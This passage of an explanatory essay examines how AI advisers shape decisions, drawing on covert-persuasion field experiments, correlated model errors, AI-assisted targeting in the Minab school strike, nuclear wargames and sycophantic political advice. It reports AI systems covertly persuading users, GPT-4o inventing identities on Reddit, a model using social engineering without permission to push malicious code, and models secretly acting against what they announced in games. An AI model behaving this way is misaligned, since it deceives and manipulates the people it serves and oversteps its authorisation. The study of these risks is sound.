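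The comparison also favors the overt conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, whereas a user in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks before the survey. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the overt conversation faded at the same rate, after a month it would be about four times that of covert persuasion, rather than ten times.

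A smaller test during the first four weeks is more relevant to people who ask for advice, because the conversations were already about the subject of the persuasion. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and gave some of them a version with comparable instructions to present social media favourably. They again did not disclose the persuasion. These users' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

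Users noticed the campaign about basic income slightly. On five-point scales, their ratings of how much the assistant was trying to persuade them were 0.13 points higher, and their willingness to keep using it was 0.14 points lower. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that could deter companies from running such campaigns. The deterrent looks weak, because users trusted the covert assistant about as much as the unmodified one and sent it about as many messages.

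### Decisions that the field experiment did not cover

Some features of the field experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it. They expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues. Other features may have made persuasion harder. The researchers told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material.

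More importantly for joint decisions, nobody had to act on their opinion. An official who asks whether to extend a training programme has raised the subject herself and needs an answer, so her adviser doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence her. When people in a similar position were choosing between investment funds, advisers with a hidden objective had large effects on their choices.

Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In a trial with about 4,000 Americans, Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) let some participants talk to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to spend less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding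 of economics stayed largely the same, so an opinion survey like the one on basic income could have missed much of the effect.

The field experiment mostly tested attempts to reverse opinions that people already had. The analysts in the Greenfields trial often had no opinion beforehand, and they mostly adopted the view the agent favored. This is a much smaller shift than changing one's politics, but the official's choices about evidence and methods are more like the analysts' choices than like a position on basic income.

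An adviser with access to an organisation's files can also influence a decision by leaving information out. The covert chatbot added remarks to its answers. If the official's adviser had read forty evaluations and summarised only the six most favourable, it would not have needed to add any argument, and she would have had no added remark to notice. Velez and colleagues expect that drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect than the one they measured.

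### Whether laboratory persuasion carries over to the world

Simon argues that persuading people is much easier than getting their attention. Ordinary use of chatbots supports this. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Simon also cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though AI arguments are nearly free, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

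*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for effects in the midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign had a chatbot text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people contacted.

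Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread. Some got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

The text-message campaign is the most useful of these examples because it used the kind of conversation that persuades people in experiments. It shows that few strangers will take part, but not how persuasive the chatbot was with those who did. The adverts are much weaker evidence about conversational AI because they don't involve a conversation. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, which could hide a small effect of AI. The influence operations date from 2024, when models were weaker, and successful covert operations are less likely to appear in public reports.

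Linch shares much of this scepticism. The October article places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly understood to include building relationships and attracting attention as well as winning arguments. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but suggests that experiments may understate how persuasive AI is because researchers follow ethical rules that a manipulator would ignore.

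Linch cites an experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on a Reddit forum without telling its users. GPT-4o posted from several anonymous accounts and changed people's minds more often than 98% of the human users did. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated arguments similar to those on the forum, the same model had ranked around the 78th percentile. On Reddit it invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. The experiment took place outside the laboratory, but people come to that forum to have their views challenged, so the chatbot did not have to get their attention first.

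AI can also reach people whose work requires them to read its messages, such as recruiters reading applications, software maintainers reviewing proposed code, and officials reading briefings they asked for. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. It also describes a security test in which a model, without permission, used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Neither case would show up in an election result.

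*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, also by Linch (2026), predicts that AI could soon be more persuasive than the best human persuaders. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that the need for people's trust limits how persuasive models can be, because that trust would fall if models began to spread lies. But readers in the AISI experiments barely noticed which claims were false, so journalists, researchers or rival companies would probably have to check the claims and expose the false ones before trust fell.

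## How one model's influence adds up across many decisions

An AI adviser's total influence depends on how much it changes each decision, how many decisions it reaches, and how consistently those changes favour the same option. Suppose an assistant shifts the chance that people choose one of two options by one percentage point in each of a million decisions. If every shift favours the same option, that option gains about 10,000 decisions. If each shift is equally likely to favour either option, the shifts nearly cancel, and one option typically ends up with a net gain of about ten decisions. People may still choose badly in the second case, but their mistakes don't add up to a change in policy.

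### How many people use the same few assistants

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites a Bloomberg report of an OpenAI briefing. OpenAI had announced 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

ChatGPT's market share depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* reports that six leading chatbots had 76 billion website and app sessions in September 2026. ChatGPT had over 81% of them, and Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek each had less than 10%. But in June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) had reported that ChatGPT no longer held half the market. Both figures could be right if many people have several assistants but use one for nearly everything.

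Nobody knows what fraction of ChatGPT sessions feed into decisions that matter. If it were one in a thousand, there would be about 61 million such decisions a month. Counts of chatbot visits also leave out models that run inside other companies' software, such as a recruiter's screening tool. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, puts sales of this kind of access at about 45% of Anthropic's revenue.

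### One hundred analysts and one adviser

Suppose 100 ministries each ask an analyst whether to count dropouts when measuring the success of a training programme. Both options are defensible. If the analysts choose independently and are equally likely to pick either option, the number who count the dropouts will nearly always fall between 40 and 60.

Now suppose they all consult one model and follow its lean 86% of the time, as the analysts in the Greenfields trial did. About 86 of them will pick the same option. To find the correlation between any two analysts, score one option as +1 and the other as −1, and assume that the model was equally likely to lean either way. Each analyst matches the lean 86% of the time and opposes it 14% of the time, so her correlation with the model is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. Two analysts resemble each other only because both resemble the model, which gives

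correlation between two analysts = (2 × 0.86 − 1)² = 0.72² ≈ 0.52

A standard formula then converts 100 correlated choices into the number of independent ones that would carry as much information:

effective number = 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.52) ≈ 1.9

The 100 analysts are equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.52 the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

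Someone who saw 86 of 100 analysts count dropouts, and thought they had worked independently, would take this as overwhelming professional support for doing so. If the model had leaned the other way, about 86 would have left dropouts out. IT之家 reports that the Greenfields researchers warn of this "false consensus" when many teams use one model with consistent defaults.

The calculation assumes that the analysts have no shared opinion of their own, don't talk to one another and all defer equally. It also assumes that the model leans the same way for everyone. When the Greenfields agent was assigned no side, it made the same choices in 91% of runs. If each analyst's copy had the usual lean 91% of the time, the effective number would rise from 1.9 to 2.8. The level of deference is less certain, because the 86% comes from agents instructed to argue for a side. The table shows how the result changes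 with weaker deference or more models.

| Situation | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts choose independently | 0 | 100 |
| One model, followed 86% of the time | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| One model, followed 70% of the time | 0.16 | 5.9 |
| One model, followed 60% of the time | 0.04 | 20 |
| Five equally popular models with unrelated leans, followed 86% of the time | 0.10 | 9.2 |
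| The same five models, but any two lean the same way on 75% of questions | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| One model with 81 users and three rivals with 9, 5 and 5, unrelated leans, followed 86% of the time | 0.35 | 2.8 |

Even weak deference to a model causes much of the harm. If analysts followed the model only 60% of the time, they would typically split 60–40. That split could easily be put down to chance, but four-fifths of the independent judgement would be gone. Having several models helps a good deal, but only if people use all of them and the models tend towards different answers.

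When a question has a right answer, correlation between decision-makers' mistakes changes how the errors are distributed but not the average accuracy. If 100 ministries each have a 5% chance of a mistake and their mistakes are independent, about five get any given question wrong, and comparison with the other 95 may expose the error. If they all follow the same adviser every time, and it has the same 5% error rate, all 100 are wrong on about one question in 20.

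### Different models, similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using different models gives people independent advice. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%.

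Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So as the leading assistants improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second assistant may become less likely to catch the ones that remain. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model to grade another. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

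Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had studied separately would agree on their mistakes more often than chance predicts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and exam questions are quite different from the judgement calls in a policy analysis.

The same study used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, and any competent recruiters would have rejected them. But if the models share a bad reason for ranking an applicant too low, applying to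 other firms won't help that applicant.

The best evidence against uniformity comes from Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent analyzed the question 20 times from scratch. Codex used as wide a variety of methods as the human teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, nearly three times as many as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

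That seems hard to reconcile with an agent that makes the same choices in 91% of runs, but the tasks differed. An agent that can report 53 versions of an analysis can vary its choices, while the Greenfields analysts had to choose one outcome, one method and one way of weighting the farms. There were signs of uniformity in the immigration study too. Codex used the same basic kind of regression in 95% of its runs, and when the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both differed from the human teams in the same direction. An official who asks for every reasonable version of an estimate will probably get more independent advice than one who asks for the best version.

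### Assistants that supply the words

Writing assistants can also give many people the same opinion. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

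Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. A version appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while a biased tool suggested how to continue their sentences. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, their attitudes moved towards the tool's position by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even when they did not accept the suggested text. Most participants were unaware of the bias.

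Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that an AI tool's biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and that they affected participants of all political leanings. Because the tool moved everyone towards one position, the shifts would add up across a population, whereas moving only people who already half agreed would have spread opinions apart. However, the researchers had deliberately biased the tool and surveyed people straight after the task, so we can infer little from the size of the shift about ordinary assistants or about opinions a month later.

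Ordinary assistants can still make people's written opinions more alike, because people rarely rewrite what they are given. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults stated their views on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then turned each person's rating, notes or draft paragraph into a written opinion. Participants were told to edit it until it reflected their views, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. A ministry that reads thousands of consultation replies could therefore be reading phrasing and emphasis that came from just three models.

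People may leave suggested text unchanged because they feel in control of it. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), users of an opinionated assistant said they were in control even while accepting its suggestions. Several acknowledged that suggestions could take a text in a direction they had not intended, but one user, asked directly about being influenced, didn't think they had been.

### Better work, but more of it alike

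AI assistance often improves each piece of work while making the collection less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. The most extreme case in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) is a toy-invention task in which all the ideas people produced alone were distinct, compared with only 6% of those produced with ChatGPT.

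The toy result is far from typical. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. The loss was greater in tasks with a narrow brief than in open-ended ones. That is a bad sign for joint decisions, because an official who needs three options for a youth employment scheme, for example, is working to a narrow brief.

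Similar choices aren't always a loss. When 52,000 chess players used AI to analyse their games, they played better and converged on similar openings, according to the same review of AI and jobs. Part of that convergence may be learning, since some openings are stronger than others. That explanation doesn't apply when the options are equally defensible, or when nobody yet knows which will work and the best way to find out is for different ministries to try different things.

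*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that as more people work with the same agent, their work gets better and takes less effort, but the variety across the group declines. Each person has little reason to use the agent less, because they get the full benefit of their better work and almost none of the harm from the lost variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites evolutionary modelling in which this kind of use spreads even as it reduces the variety that groups depend on.

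### Why one change reaches every user

The company behind an assistant serves its users with many identical copies of a few models, usually with the same system prompt. If the company replaces the model or edits the prompt, conversations everywhere start to use the new version. In the example of the 100 analysts, reversing the model's lean would cut the number who count the dropouts from about 86 to about 14, with no new evidence and no debate. A change of fashion among human statisticians would take years to have that effect, and people would argue about it along the way.

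When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code a short instruction to look for findings that supported a hypothesis about immigration, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its numerical estimates hardly changed. The agent mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, so a reader who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. The instruction was part of the task, and nobody has tested it as a hidden setting for millions of users. But when the researchers instead gave the agents the outlook of an anti-immigration researcher, the agents chose different methods and still reached much the same estimates and verdicts.

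Companies can introduce model changes gradually, some business customers stay on an older version, and a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. Corrections also spread as fast as mistakes. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI withdrew it for everyone, whereas a bad habit taught in a generation of textbooks can persist after their authors have died.

### Competition, choice and the errors people already share

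Competition is the most obvious check on a single model's influence, and it is increasing. Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, describes a market that is both growing and fragmenting. By the table's figures, moving from one dominant model to five equally popular ones would raise the effective number of analysts from about two to nine, but only to about three if the five often leaned the same way. Competition probably protects people better against a lean that one company has inserted, which its rivals have no reason to copy, than against one that all the models have learned from similar data.

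Users may also choose assistants that already agree with them, which would preserve disagreement among users. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It compared advisers that shared a participant's reasons with advisers that recommended the decision matching the participant's values. People who had only read the advice preferred advisers that shared their reasons. When they had to pick an adviser for new tasks, some of which gave the adviser more autonomy, their choices shifted towards advisers that recommended the decisions they favoured.

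A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 settings. On average, the advice moved people away from the side they already leaned towards, even though the AI was measurably sycophantic. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted that flattering advice would push people further towards that side. Participants also did not prefer more sycophantic versions. This is good news about polarisation, but it weakens the argument that agreeable assistants will keep people's judgements independent, because people who start on opposite sides make more similar choices when they both move towards the middle.

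Users are also unlikely to abandon an assistant because of a bias they can't see. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment that found little effect on political views. They then used a program trained on human preferences to score the chatbot's covertly persuasive replies against openly persuasive replies to the same messages. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. They did not compare covert replies with neutral ones, so this shows only that a market would penalize open persuasion more than covert persuasion.

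The last objection, that the 100 analysts were never independent, is a fair correction to the arithmetic. Professionals read the same textbooks and copy one another, and estate agents who see the same asking price anchor on it together. If the analysts' choices already had a correlation of 0.1 before they used AI, their effective number would have been about nine, and the model would have removed seven independent judgements, not 98. But shared training doesn't always produce agreement. The 73 human teams in the immigration study had the same data and question, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

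Human errors also tend to stay within a profession or a country. Economists as a group have different blind spots from auditors, which is partly why auditors check economists' work. If the analyst who evaluates the training programme, the auditor who reviews the evaluation and the journalist who reports on it all consult the same model, they may overlook the same thing.

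## AI advice in war, government and the courts

An AI adviser can have great influence through only a few decisions, because some decisions matter far more than others. A general or a minister may ask it only a few questions a day, but each answer can affect thousands of people who never see it. Swaying an election with a chatbot first requires getting millions of strangers to talk to it, while swaying a war or a budget may require influencing only a dozen people, who already read what their advisers send them.

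People who hold public power also work under conditions that make bad advice harder to catch. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the evidence, and deadlines leave insiders little time to do it. Feedback is often poor too, since a judge who keeps a defendant in jail, for example, never finds out whether he would have come back for his trial. When officials act on bad advice, the harm can fall on other people, as when an officer approves a strike on the wrong building.

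### From data to an approved target

The best-known military AI adviser is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It draws on satellite and drone images, other intelligence and databases of known sites. Image-recognition software marks objects such as vehicles and buildings, and other software combines the marks with existing records to suggest what each object is. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven in its 2026 war against Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was also used alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest, but The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on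 the first day.

Under American doctrine, people then check each proposed target. Intelligence staff vet it by testing the evidence that the site has been correctly identified. Others validate it by assessing whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war. They compare the location with a list of protected sites and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander then approves or refuses the strike.

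A commander who approves a strike is mostly judging a file, which normally contains a location, a description of the target, a proposed weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. The commander can see whether the file is complete and the strike seems proportionate, but can't tell from the description whether a building that was a barracks ten years ago still is one. If the earlier checks relied on the same old record, the commander's approval provides no new evidence that the building is still a barracks.

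Speed makes this worse. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds per target, and twenty teams splitting the work would have about 29 minutes. The number of teams is not public, and planners had chosen some targets beforehand, so the real reviews may have taken longer.

AI does save labour in targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American corps that, using Maven, needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. But some of the people such a system replaces might have noticed a mistake.

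### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, near a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

The first official explanations were human error and outdated data. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that they thought it was a common kind of human mistake in wartime. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a report by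 the news site Semafor in which former military officials also blamed human error rather than AI.

Later reports described how the old data stayed in use. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but it never reached the targeting system. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). ProPublica documents that the Pentagon had also cut its programme for protecting civilians the year before.

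The claim that AI contributed to the strike rests mainly on a Bloomberg investigation from September. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings accurately, but its headline overstates them, because AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon had published nothing. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

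Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the recommendation, because a person makes the final call in every joint decision.

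The early and later accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, and software may then have turned it into a recommendation that other people trusted. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but moved it into operations faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures repeated by Air Force Times. But better image recognition might not have helped at Minab, because the system reportedly held an old description of a real building. An analyst working from the same record could have made the same mistake.

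It is much harder to say whether a slower process without AI would have spared the school. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners located their intended target wrongly and their databases failed to show where the embassy was. Those planners had fewer targets and did not use AI. An investigation could partly answer the question for Minab by establishing who opened the file, how long they spent on it and whether it contained a recent image.

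The public has no such account. Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months and would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. EconoTimes reports that a United Nations mission has found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

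US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help, because software can compare thousands of old records with new images far more cheaply than analysts can. But it would also give reviewers another recommendation that they might trust too readily. If the checking software used the same databases as Maven, it could repeat the error it was meant to catch.

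### How readily people follow AI advice on a military task

Unlike the Minab reports, experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, at least on simple tasks. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

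People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers most often after AI advice. Their estimated rate was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much and those who know more are more selective.

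However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Among participants who did badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70% in cases where the advice could correct or mislead them.

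Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed about 8% of the wrong AI advice they were offered and the public about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

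Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Their evidence is that both groups kept their first answer after correct advice in about 45% of trials. That comparison looks unsound, because they seem to have counted rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, where keeping the first answer meant following the advice. The number of trials they counted is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice.

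The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is still encouraging, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets could also see the evidence for themselves, which a commander reading a file on a distant building usually can't. Deference to the AI is hardest to avoid when the commander can't check the evidence directly.

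Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. An officer whose only lesson from Minab was to distrust software could make the same mistake.

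### Language models in wargames

General-purpose language models can also recommend what a government should do in a crisis, and researchers have tested this with wargames. In an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, models ran invented countries, and most escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

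The most detailed simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents occasionally made an action more extreme than the model had intended. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

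| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic strikes or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Tactical nuclear use was common, however. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. When one side took nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

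Deadlines mattered as much as the choice of model. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its matches. A ministry that tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it too cautious. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

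The models were also playing a game that someone had to win, and their briefings described one leader as tolerant of risk. Results are very different when a model answers a single question as an adviser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five options in 76 crises, with real nuclear-armed states as the decision-makers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

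When people make decisions with an AI, how much its answers vary may matter more than their average. Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president's adviser who asked only once would receive a firm recommendation with a rationale, and no indication that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation.

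None of these simulations included a human leader receiving the advice. They can show what a model tends to recommend, but the danger also depends on whether staff would remove the recommendation before it reached a leader, and how often a leader would adopt it. A leader with no settled view might adopt a threat because it appeared first on the list, as the analysts in the Greenfields trial adopted their agent's choices. A leader who finds nuclear war repugnant might stop using the model. To find out how the advice affects decisions, researchers would have to give the same crisis to teams with and without an AI adviser, and randomly vary whether the adviser leans towards force or restraint. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their rates don't show whether the models were more hawkish than the people they might advise.

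### Ministers and officials who consult chatbots

In civilian government, the known cases are mostly mundane. In March 2025, New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what terms such as "quantum" meant and which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience. In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used chatbots for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether to take the opposite view. His spokesman said Kristersson did not share sensitive information.

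In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had drafted it. The law seems sensible, but his 35 colleagues had no chance to ask what ChatGPT had left out.

These cases show that politicians use chatbots, but not that a chatbot changed a policy. Kyle's question about small businesses comes closest, because the answer could have shaped how a minister saw a problem, but we can't tell from the record whether it did. Official registers won't help much. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* studied three governments and drew on public registers such as Germany's "marketplace of AI opportunities" and a Swiss project database. These registers list projects that an office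 has set up, so they would miss a minister typing a question into a phone.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which an AI advises an individual, such as a politician. The AI has more information than the individual about some fact that affects how well a choice will turn out. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the individual feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what that person would like to believe. This incentive does not require the AI to have political views, and could plausibly arise from the ordinary practice of training chatbots on users' approval.

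A much simpler example than theirs shows what follows. Suppose the labour ministry's training programme truly raised employment by two points, and the AI reports

0.6 × the true effect + 0.4 × the effect the listener hopes for

A minister who hopes for six points is told 3.6 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6), while a rival who hopes for zero is told 1.2. If both take the answers at face value, they leave with different beliefs about the same fact, and each thinks an informed adviser has confirmed their belief. This illustrates Egorov and Sonin's result that people who underestimate the AI's incentive mistake political accommodation for information.

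A minister who knows about the tilt can correct for it by subtracting 2.4 and dividing by 0.6, which gives the right answer if the advice was exact. But real advice is vague. If its wording leaves half a point of uncertainty, dividing by 0.6 increases that to 0.8 points. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that sophisticated individuals can filter out the predictable political slant but still learn less, because the AI's messages vary less with the truth.

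Their model describes individuals in general, and officials could do better or worse. A minister has civil servants who can check the figures, but her hopes are also public, so a chatbot with web search could look them up. The model also assumes the AI's motive rather than measuring it. In Schwardmann's experiment, measurably sycophantic advice still moved people away from the side they favoured, which suggests that an AI's tendency to accommodate users may often be too weak to outweigh its other aims. If the AI also aims strongly enough for accuracy, even a tilted answer can leave a badly informed minister better informed.

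### Judges who see a risk score

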